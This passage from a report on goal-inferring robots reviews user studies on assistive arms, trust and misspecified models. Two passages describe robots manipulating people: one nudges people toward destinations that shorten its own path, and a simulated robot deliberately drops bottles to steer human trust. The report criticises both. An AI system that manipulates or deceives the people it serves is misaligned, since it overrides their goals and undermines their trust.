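| Rating, all trials | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Here, with hindsight optimization, people were idle for 1.2 seconds less than with the fixed robot, but the team took 7.3 seconds longer. This was partly because the other two robots could use a faster motion planner. In the abstract of an earlier report on the task, *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues (2016) write that the method outperforms predict-then-act models. They cite fewer collisions and less human idling, but the method came last by completion time.

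In the statistical analysis, collisions lowered the ratings, but the choice of method made no separate difference. The method could still have affected people's opinions by preventing collisions, its main benefit, because the analysis compared trials with the same collision outcome and so excluded that effect. Across all trials, the slowest robot had the highest average rating, though the differences are too small to mean much.

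The fixed robot also did well whenever it avoided a collision, even though it ignored what the person was doing. People may care less about whether a robot infers their goals than about whether it keeps out of their way.

### A robot that changed people's destinations

In *Visual Proactivity*, the robot tried to influence the person's choice as well as predict it. Thirty people aged 20 to 64 each walked towards four destinations while a wheeled robot came to meet them as if to take an object. Each person did this with three versions of the robot. The reactive version drove towards the person's current position, and the anticipatory version drove towards where the person would probably be 2.5 seconds later.

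The proactive version also worked out which destination was closest to itself. If the person seemed to be heading for a different one, it drove towards a point between the two to hint that the person should change course. If the hint failed, it either went to the person's destination or slowed down and asked which one to use.

The proactive runs took an average of 8.3 seconds longer, but people's median rating for whether the robot's speed was appropriate was 5 out of 7 for all three versions. People rated the anticipatory and proactive versions higher for contribution, fluency and timing, and these differences remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

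However, ratings did not differ significantly on seven of the 14 questions about the robot's efficacy, or on most of the seven questions meant to test whether people preferred the proactive version. The paper nevertheless concludes that the proactive robot improved task efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with the longer times.

The proactive robot did seem to change what people did. The paper reports that in 54 percent of the trials that ended at one of the two middle destinations, the person had first headed for an outer one. In 30 percent of cases the robot gave way, and in 16 percent it asked. The exact figures are doubtful, because the study sent each person to every destination once. Even if everyone had abandoned the outer destinations, the first figure could be only 50 percent. But people also reported that the proactive robot influenced their decisions significantly more, so the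 effect is probably real.

A robot that does this has changed the goal it was supposed to serve. That may be harmless if the person only wants to hand over an object and doesn't care where. But if she chose the far corner because her next job is there, persuading her to stop halfway shortens the robot's journey and lengthens hers. The robot can't distinguish these cases because its rule uses only positions and directions of travel, not her reason for choosing the corner.

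The study can't distinguish them either. The researchers assigned the destinations, so participants gave up nothing of their own by switching. Someone carrying a heavy box to a place they had chosen might respond very differently.

A robot that changes people's goals can also seem better at inferring them than it is. If an evaluator compares the robot's prediction with the goal the person ends up pursuing, the prediction counts as correct whenever the person gives in to the robot. Javdani and colleagues avoided this in the feeding study by having people say which bite they wanted before they started steering, and by counting a trial as a success only if they got that bite. Pandya and colleagues' third robot was more cautious, and tried to lead only when the person seemed undecided.

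### Letting the robot assign the work

People sometimes prefer the robot to take charge. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2014), studied who should schedule the work in a manufacturing team. They expected that giving workers some control over the schedule would best combine efficiency with satisfaction. According to Javdani and colleagues, the study instead found that people were willing to let the robot decide if this helped the team work together more fluently.

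This fits with the complaint about the marshmallow. A schedule determines who does each step and when, but the product stays the same. Someone who lets a robot decide the order of assembly gives up much less than someone who lets it choose her food. Designers should therefore be careful about using evidence from factories to justify robots that make decisions in people's homes.

Even in a factory, letting the robot lead can have a drawback for people who prefer it. Javdani and colleagues also describe a 2017 study by Gombolay's group in which people had less situational awareness, or understanding of what was going on around them, when the machine assigned the tasks. Measuring completion times or asking people which robot they prefer would not reveal this. Reduced awareness could matter a great deal if the robot breaks down and somebody has to take over its schedule.

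### Possible explanations

Loss of control can't fully explain why people dislike a robot that saves them time, though it is the most obvious reason. In both joystick studies, people felt less in control with hindsight optimization than with blending, but in the feeding study they liked hindsight optimization more. People may give up control more readily when the robot takes over something tedious. Turning the fork required repeatedly switching between control modes, while grasping a cup needed little rotation. Javdani and colleagues add that in earlier work where users preferred more control, keeping it made no measurable difference to their completion times.

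Unpredictability explains some of the complaints about hindsight optimization, such as one person's remark that it "did things that I was not expecting." But the reactive robot in the cart factory was highly predictable, and although one participant praised it for that, the group as a whole rated its contribution poorly. The naive robot in the diamond game was also easy to predict, and it led to the best scores, but people didn't think it took much account of them. Predictability seems to help people plan around a robot without necessarily making them regard it as a good partner.

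People may also rate a robot more highly for looking busy. In the cart factory, both partners moved at the same time for 32 percent of the task with the anticipatory robot and 23 percent with the reactive one, and a member of the reactive group complained that "the robot just sat there." Simultaneous work also had the clearest effect on ratings in Weiss and colleagues' videos. An evaluator could test this explanation by adding a robot that moves as much as the predictive one but chooses its targets at random. The fixed gift-wrapping robot comes close to this, and its ratings in trials without collisions suggest that constant activity improves ratings somewhat.

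Novelty could raise or lower the ratings. One cart builder found the robot's anticipation "impressive and exciting," a reaction that might fade with repeated use. Someone in the grasping study disliked hindsight optimization at first but began to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. That study gave people only three recorded grasps with each system, and Huang and Mutlu's sessions lasted 30 minutes. Even Fu and colleagues' study stopped after three runs of the same scene. Separating first impressions from settled opinions would take weeks of use, and *Visual Proactivity* leaves such long-term testing to future work.

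The best explanation for these results is whether people wanted the particular help they got. They welcomed early help with turning the fork, but were frustrated when the robot waited until the hard part was over, and they didn't want it to choose their food. In the cart factory, people had little reason to care how the robot organised its tools, and most criticism of the anticipatory robot was that it should anticipate even more. But this evidence comes largely from comments people made afterwards, and it is easy to decide in hindsight that people must have wanted the help they rated highly. A better test would be to ask people beforehand which parts of the job they would hand over, then check whether their answers predict their ratings.

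### What to ask besides which robot people prefer

Asking which robot people prefer is useful for choosing between two designs, but it doesn't tell a designer what to change. These questions are more informative:

1. **Before the task: what do you want to end up with?** Afterwards, ask whether they got it. If they changed their mind, ask why, and whether they would make the original choice if they were alone.
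2. **Which parts of the job would you like the robot to do, and which would you rather keep?** The answers should be about specific steps, such as turning the fork or choosing the bite.
3. **Did you have enough control?** This differs from asking how much control they had. People in the feeding study felt less in control with hindsight optimization than with blending and still preferred it.
4. **When did you have to work against the robot?** Play back a recording and ask them to point out the moments. Joystick data can show that someone pushed against the help, but not whether they disliked its direction, its timing or the fact that it came at all.
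5. **What will the robot do next, and what is left to do?** Pause the task to ask this, because people can't reliably reconstruct afterwards what they knew at the time. Wrong answers indicate poor situational awareness, however satisfied the person is.
6. **How did you feel about your own performance?** This could reveal the self-blame that Hoffman and Breazeal found.
7. **Would you leave the help switched on tomorrow?** Better still, provide a switch and record how often people use it over several weeks.

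A designer can also measure how much people value control by varying how much time the robot's help would save them. Suppose users choose to steer unaided when help would save 3 seconds, but accept it when it would save 12. They then value control of that step at between 3 and 12 seconds, and trials with savings in between would narrow the range. The value will probably differ between steps and between people, so the robot may need a separate setting for each. The measurements should also come from the people who will use the robot. In the feeding study, volunteers who could pick up a fork themselves tested an arm meant for people with disabilities.

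## What goes wrong when the robot infers the wrong goal

Liu and colleagues' 2016 robot had the wrong goal 27 percent of the time and still saved time, because it could turn around instantly and every task on the screen needed doing. Few real tasks meet both conditions. A robot that has started pouring soup can't retrace its path, and a person who keeps having to push a robot arm away will soon switch it off. The remedy also depends on the cause of the error. Adding goals to the list, for example, doesn't help if the robot's own movements caused the error.

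### Causes and their signs

Sometimes the person simply moves less directly than the model assumes. Suppose she starts at (0,0), with the cup at (4,3) and the plate at (4,−3), and each has a prior of 0.50. She wants the plate, but there is spilled coffee on the floor just to the east and south of her, and the robot can't see it. She walks around the spill, and the robot's belief in the cup changes like this:

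| Her step | Belief in the cup, β = 1 | Belief in the cup, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| East | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| East | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| South | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| South | 0.17 | 0.01 |

A robot that starts to help when its belief reaches 0.80 would set off for the cup after her second step at β = 1, and after her first at β = 3. If the robot could detect the spill, it would rule out every move but north and west, and at β = 1 her first step would raise its belief in the cup only to 0.59. A designer who finds such errors in recordings should therefore check the map before changing β. When the map is right and the person is distracted, she doubles back or pauses, and the robot's belief shifts from one goal to another during a single errand.

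If her goal is missing from the list, she takes an efficient path to somewhere the robot hasn't considered. In the earlier example of the unlisted kettle, she took three steps north in a row. Someone wandering aimlessly would take three steps in the same direction only one time in 16. Unexpected steps that keep going in the same direction are a hint that a goal is missing, and the hint is much stronger if she stops to do something where the robot has no candidate goal.

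A person who changes her goal moves sensibly towards one listed object and then towards another, which can be impossible to distinguish from a detour. Someone who set out for the cup and changed her mind after three steps could take exactly the five steps in the table. In either case, the robot should help with the plate for the next few seconds. The difference matters if the robot learns from the episode, because counting the cup as an abandoned choice would change the prior it uses tomorrow.

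The robot's own help can also alter the actions it uses as evidence. If it blocks the way to the plates, the person may take the glasses instead, and the robot will then infer that she wanted the glasses all along. When she controls the arm with a joystick, the signs of this problem are that the robot grows more confident about her goal while she gives no command, and that her commands oppose the arm's movement. The robot can test for the problem by briefly pausing its help. If she immediately steers somewhere else, the help was probably holding her back.

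### What wrong help costs

Dragan and Srinivasa's user study compared timid and aggressive help, both when the robot's prediction was right and when it was wrong. The joystick example shows why the difference matters. The arm is at (1,0), and the person wants the cup but pushes due north. The table gives the arm's initial progress towards the cup in units per second, assuming its full speed is one.

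| Help | Weight of the robot's command | Robot has inferred the cup | Robot has inferred the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Timid | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Aggressive | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

Aggressive help makes the user's progress a third faster if the robot has inferred the right goal. If the goal is wrong, her progress is five times slower, and the arm drifts south while she pushes north. Timid help toward the wrong goal still lets the arm go roughly where she pushes it, so she can reach the cup without a struggle. It also keeps her in control long enough for the robot to learn from her commands.

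A user study can test only a few layouts, so it may miss the ones where the robot fails. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched for such layouts in a simulation where a user steers an arm towards one of two or three bottles while the robot helps by hindsight optimization. The search program, MAP-Elites, divides the possible trials into categories, for example by both the distance between the bottles and how unsteadily the user steers. It keeps the slowest trial found in each category, then makes small changes to the stored trials to look for slower ones.

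Each search ran 10,000 trials in about 20 minutes on a 64-core computer. With two bottles, MAP-Elites found trials for 63 percent of the combinations of distance and unsteadiness, compared with 48 percent for random trials. Random trials cluster around average distances and unsteadiness, so they miss many unusual cases.

The robot predictably failed when the bottles were close together and the user steered poorly. But it also failed when a user who steered almost perfectly wanted a bottle directly behind another one. The arm stopped at the near bottle on its way to the far one and did not reach the far bottle within the 10-second limit, although the user was still steering towards it.

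Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two features of the program. To help with the final alignment, it assigned a lower cost to any goal close to the gripper. This raised its estimate of the probability that the user wanted whichever bottle the arm was near, so moving toward the wrong bottle reinforced the error. Counting only the user's commands as evidence doesn't prevent this, because the program still interprets each command from the arm's current position. In addition, the simulated user pushed less hard as the arm neared the next point on the planned path, so the robot's movement could cancel the user's.

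Removing the lower cost solved the problem in both examples. A full-strength push also solved it, so a real user could always free the arm, but only by pushing hard against it. Other proposed fixes are scaling the low-cost zone to the distance between the objects, penalising actions that make the robot very sure of one goal, and allowing for a change of goal.

They then used the same search on policy blending and found collisions even with a nearly perfect user, when the user and the robot steered around opposite sides of an obstacle. Hindsight optimization avoided these collisions. They reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a joystick, so the problem isn't confined to simulation.

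The search is designed to find failures, so its results don't show how often users would encounter them. It is still an easy way to decide what to test before inviting participants. A study with three objects side by side would never have revealed the problem with bottles in a line, an arrangement people often use on shelves.

### Noticing that no listed goal fits

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use β to detect a missing goal, which the robot can't do from its probabilities once it has divided them by S. Instead of treating β as a fact about how rational the person is, they treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model currently fits her, and call it model confidence. The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it with each movement. If the goal is uncertain too, it updates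 every pair of goal and β together, as Lu and colleagues' robot does:

P(g, β | movement) ∝ P(movement | g, β) × P(g, β)

Between movements, the program also slightly flattens the belief over β, so that older observations count for less and a robot that has lost confidence can regain it.

Suppose the robot starts with β equally likely to be 0.2, 1 or 3, and lists only the cup and the plate. The person walks north from (0,0) towards the unlisted kettle at (0,6). Leaving out the evening-out step, the beliefs are:

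| | Start | After 3 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| β = 3 | 0.33 | 0.07 | less than 0.01 |
| Cup, estimating β | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Cup, with β fixed at 1 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Estimating β keeps the robot from becoming almost certain that the person wants the cup, but a probability of 0.80 is still enough for many robots to start helping. The shift towards β = 0.2 is a clearer warning that the inferred goal may be wrong, so the robot needs a rule that uses β directly.

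*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020, extending their 2018 conference paper) gives the robot a way to test whether any of its candidate goals explains what the person is doing. For each goal, the robot finds the most probable β. If this value is below a threshold for every goal, the robot stops and asks for clarification. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot in the example would stop after the fourth of the six steps to the kettle, because until then the most probable β for the cup is still 1.

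#### Tests with people walking

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation where a drone had to cross the same room. They compared a drone that estimated β, its confidence in the model, with two that kept β fixed, one at 0.05 (almost no confidence) and the other at 10 (very high confidence).

When people walked straight to a goal the drones knew about, all three drones flew safely, and estimating β did not slow the drone down. When people walked around a coffee spill the drones didn't know about, the one that estimated β generally kept further from them than the other two and reached its destination sooner. When people walked to two listed places and then to an unlisted one, the three drones kept similar distances from them, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

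The results show that a robot can become more cautious when it needs to, instead of being cautious all the time. However, the people in the recordings couldn't react to the drone, so the tests leave out one of the four causes of error. The drone also only had to stay out of people's way, and keeping its distance wouldn't be enough for a robot that has to help them.

#### Tests with people guiding an arm

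Bobu and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot had to infer how people wanted it to move. In this report's terms, that is a preference rather than a goal, but the calculation is the same. The robot considered three things people might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop.

Twelve people guided the robot's arm by hand. When they were told to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct goal. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own body, a goal the robot had no way to represent, it had low confidence in every goal it could consider. The method worked as intended in both cases.

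The robot did less well in two further tests. In one, people again kept the cup away from their body but started from a different position, and some of their movements happened to avoid the laptop too. The robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. In the other test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's model predicted that they would lower the cup at once and then move it sideways, but most people lowered it gradually. Although the correct goal was among those the robot could consider, it interpreted a single demonstration as noise and needed all 12 to identify the goal clearly.

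The two tests illustrate the main objection to estimating confidence, which is that the robot can err in either direction. It may mistake the pursuit of a missing goal for a slightly careless pursuit of a listed one, or it may treat an ordinary way of pursuing a listed goal as evidence that something is missing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the first problem gets worse as the list grows, because a longer list can explain almost anything. The only solution they see is to get more input from the person, ideally in varied situations, until no single explanation fits all of it.

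In the kettle example, the robot would do better to ask than to wait for that much evidence. Low confidence is a good reason to ask an open question such as "What do you need?" Asking the person to choose between the cup and the plate would not help, because they want neither.

#### Learning from a push

A robot that is already moving has to judge each correction quickly, and updating every pair would take too long. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how efficient the push was:

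β = k ÷ (2λ × (size of the push² − size of the smallest push²))

The smallest push is the gentlest one that would have changed the things the robot knows about by the same amount. The constant k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. In the model, λ sets how strongly people avoid effort. If someone pushes the arm straight down, bringing the cup closer to the table explains nearly all of the push, so β is high. If they mainly twist the gripper to level the cup and lower it only slightly, most of their effort is unexplained, so β is low and the robot changes its plans very little.

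Another 12 people compared this method, on a real arm, with one that learned from every push. When the robot could represent what people were correcting, the two methods did equally well. When people corrected the angle of the cup, which the robot couldn't represent, the robot that learned from every push wrongly changed its height above the table as well. The robot that estimated β made significantly fewer of these mistakes, and people noticed the difference.

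But they did not rate it significantly higher for understanding what they wanted or for completing the task. This makes sense, because ignoring a correction prevents further damage without giving the person what she asked for. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working close to someone may dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on. It is reasonable for the robot not to learn from such a correction, but risky for it to keep moving, since the person may be pushing away an arm that is about to hit her. The arm should give way to every push, whether or not the robot learns anything from it.

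Confidence needs checking just as much when a vision-language model supplies the candidate goals or their probabilities. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that most research measures how often such a model ranks the right action first. It adds that the model's stated confidence may not match its reliability when it has seen only the start of an action. A designer should compare the model's stated probabilities with its record on similar cases before using them in a threshold.

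### Faces and brain signals

People often show that something is wrong before they correct it, and in principle a robot could watch for this. Infobae, an Argentine news site, describes *Bad Idea or Good Prediction?*, a study by Maria Teresa Parreira, Wendy Ju and others at Cornell, presented at a robotics conference in 2026. They showed six vision-language models short videos of risky situations, such as a small child carrying an overfull cup of coffee, and asked whether each would end well or badly. The best model was right 70 percent of the time. When the models saw only the faces of people watching the scenes, they were right between 44.5 and 53.8 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve if good and bad endings were equally common. Some models gave the same answer for every face.

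The tests included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, so newer models may do better. In earlier work, the team reportedly trained models to predict the endings from the same faces, which suggests that the faces contain the information and that general-purpose models fail to use it. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026) reports a related weakness in preliminary tests. When vision-language models were asked to anticipate whether someone would interact with a robot, they often relied only on whether the person was coming closer.

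These studies concern onlookers and passers-by, and a person working with a robot may react differently. Someone concentrating on chopping onions may not change her expression when the robot picks up the wrong bowl, and if she frowns, it may be because of the onions rather than the robot's mistake.

Brain signals could give an earlier warning. The Mexican magazine Expansión describes work at Oklahoma State University on the error-related potential, an electrical pattern the brain produces when a person notices a mistake, before the body can correct it. The user wears a cap of electrodes, and when a program detects the pattern, the robot can slow down, stop or return some control to the user. Formal safety rules limit the robot's response so that a misread signal doesn't lead to something more dangerous.

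The article gives no figures for how often the program detects errors or raises false alarms. Even a perfect detector would show only that the person noticed an error, and the robot would still have to work out whether it had the wrong goal or was holding the right cup badly. For now, a face or brain signal is better suited to slowing the robot down than to choosing its next goal. Wearing an electrode cap is also a burden for someone laying a table, though a person who already depends on a robot arm might accept it.

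### Getting back to the right goal

Recovery is easier if the robot begins with help it can undo. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.80 to the person wanting the cup. Moving the gripper halfway to the cup saves 5 seconds if the robot is right and wastes 3 if it is wrong, for an average saving of 3.4 seconds. Picking the cup up saves 10 seconds if the robot is right but wastes 30 if it is wrong, because it has to put the cup back and start again. The average saving is then only 2 seconds. At a probability of 0.95, picking the cup up is better, saving 8 seconds on average against 4.6. Huang and Mutlu's café robot also limited itself to reversible help.

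When the robot loses confidence, it should return control without making the situation worse. For a joystick-controlled arm, that can mean reducing the weight of the robot's command to zero while the arm keeps following the user. A robot carrying its own load can't let go, so it should hold still or move back along a path known to be clear. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that a gentle command could fail where a strong one succeeded, so designers should test the handover with light pressure on the joystick, which is all some users can apply.

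The robot must then accept the correction, and it may not if it is already very sure of the wrong goal. Suppose the person in the spill example presses a "no" button as the robot sets off for the cup after her first step. She would press it 95 percent of the time if the cup were wrong and 2 percent of the time by accident if it were right. At β = 1, the robot's belief in the cup falls from 0.77 to 0.07. At β = 3, it falls only from 0.97 to about 0.4, because the robot was so sure of the cup that it still treats an accidental press as fairly likely. A designer can prevent this by capping the belief, as Fu and colleagues do, or by making an explicit "no" rule out a goal until the person does something new.

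If the person has no button for correcting the robot, she can correct it only through her actions, so those actions need to be able to change the robot's belief about her goal. In Lazarski and Fisac's building task, a robot that took the person's actions literally could start with a belief that none of her sensible moves would overturn. Their analysis leaves out moves that make no sense for either shape, such as putting a block far from the others, but they remark that a robot would typically lose confidence after seeing one and choose not to act. In a kitchen, the equivalent might be taking the cup out of the robot's gripper and putting it back on the shelf. A robot that carries on after that has a serious fault, even if its average accuracy is high.

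After a correction, the robot should also check whether the cause of its mistake is still there. If the person's goal was missing from the robot's list, the robot can add it at once, and a language model may be able to suggest others. If the robot's help was distorting the evidence, the robot should discard what it inferred while helping. Otherwise it will make the same mistake again a few seconds later.

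### Trust after a mistake

A wrong inference can affect how people treat the robot long after they have corrected the mistake. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes an online study of how 222 people's trust in a robot changed. Participants watched videos of a robot arm clearing three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm moved towards an object, they could let it continue or take over. They rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7 at the start and after every object.

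Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. Failure reduced trust more when trust had been higher beforehand. When the person took over, trust stayed about the same or dropped slightly, so a robot can't gain trust unless people let it attempt the task.

The task's scoring could give people a reason to take over. Clearing the glass earned three points and breaking it lost nine, while taking over earned nothing. A person should therefore let the robot try only if she thinks its chance of success is above 9 ÷ (3 + 9), or 0.75, which is the same formula used to decide when a robot should act. The threshold is 0.67 for the can and zero for a bottle, which loses no points if it falls. People took over most often for the glass and least often for the bottles, and less often as their trust grew.

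Chen and colleagues used these results to plan the order of the work. Their robot cleared the bottles first, to build trust, and left the glass until last. A robot that ignored trust began with the glass because it was worth the most. In an online test with 201 people, starting with the bottles reduced how often participants took over from the robot by 31 percent for the glass and 54 percent for the can. In a test with a real arm and 20 people, the reductions were 71 percent for the glass and 100 percent for the can. Both orders could have earned the same points, but starting with the bottles earned significantly more because people let the robot finish.

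The robot always succeeded in those two tests. Chen and colleagues studied a robot likely to break the glass only in simulation. If the person seemed too trusting, the best plan was for the robot to drop bottles deliberately, so that she would take over when it reached for the glass. This worked slightly better than trying to maximise trust. It is hard to recommend in a home, where she would have to pick up the bottles and might later find out that the robot had dropped them on purpose. The robot arm in the study couldn't speak, but a robot that can should tell the person that it often drops glasses.

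All of these failures were in handling objects. If a robot skilfully fetches the wrong object, the person may still trust it to handle things but doubt that it can tell what she wants. A single trust score can't separate the two, and Chen and colleagues suggest that several scores might be more accurate. They also found that successes early in the task raised trust more than the same successes later. This probably applies to goal inference too, so a new robot should first act on its inferences where mistakes do little harm.

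Trust can also recover when a robot corrects its mistakes. In *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2021), 252 people online watched ten-second videos of a simulated arm serving water or picking up a faulty gear. When the arm made a mistake, such as reaching for the wrong place, viewers typed a warning. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was between 1.3 and 1.6 after the mistakes and about 4.2 after viewers saw the robot correct them.

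That is a large recovery, but the study probably makes recovering trust look easier than it is. Every corrected video ended in success, whereas the program that interpreted the warnings would have chosen the right correction only 67 percent of the time. The tutorial also suggested ratings to the participants, apparently including "distrust" and "completely distrust" for a failed grasp. Luo and colleagues conclude that trust returned to 73 percent of its initial level, but they set that initial level themselves instead of measuring it. The study supports the modest conclusion that a prompt, successful correction helps, but it doesn't show what happens when the robot makes repeated mistakes in a short time.

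### Wasted effort and physical danger

A robot can infer the wrong goal without putting anyone in danger. If it slowly brings a cup to someone who wanted a plate, it wastes her time. A robot that correctly infers that she wants the plate can still hit her hand while fetching it. Designers should therefore record wrong inferences and near-collisions separately, because a single error rate would not show that a robot is dangerous on the rare occasions when it infers the wrong goal.

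The two problems connect when the robot uses its inference to predict where the person will be. If it expects her to go north to the cup, it may treat the space to the south as free. Fisac and colleagues deal with this by turning the belief over β into a map of where she could be at each moment. The map is narrow when confidence is high, and as confidence falls it spreads out in every direction, so the drone has to leave more room. The drone rejects any path with a collision probability above 1 percent at any point. It also allows for its own flight errors, using the engineers' advance calculation of the farthest it could stray from its path.

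The calculation sensibly doesn't assume that the person will step aside. But it uses the risk at the most dangerous single moment as the risk for the whole path, which Fisac and colleagues admit is too low. They rely on constant replanning to compensate. More fundamentally, the 1 percent figure is only as reliable as the model of the person, so it can't be the final safeguard.

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, relies on protective measures that apply whatever goal the robot has inferred. Where people and robots share a workspace, these measures include keeping a monitored distance or limiting the force and pressure of contact. They depend on what the robot can measure about distance, speed and force. A designer has to work out the exact limits from the standard for each installation, based on its risk assessment. The standard is written for industry,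 so a robot that meets it isn't automatically suitable for a family kitchen.

A designer can still use goal inference to make the robot more careful than the limits require, for instance by slowing the arm when the person seems to be reaching for the same plate. But it is unsafe to let the robot move faster or closer to her than it could with no information about her goal, even when it assigns a probability of 0.99 to her heading for the cup. In the spill example, the robot assigned that probability while she was moving toward the plate.
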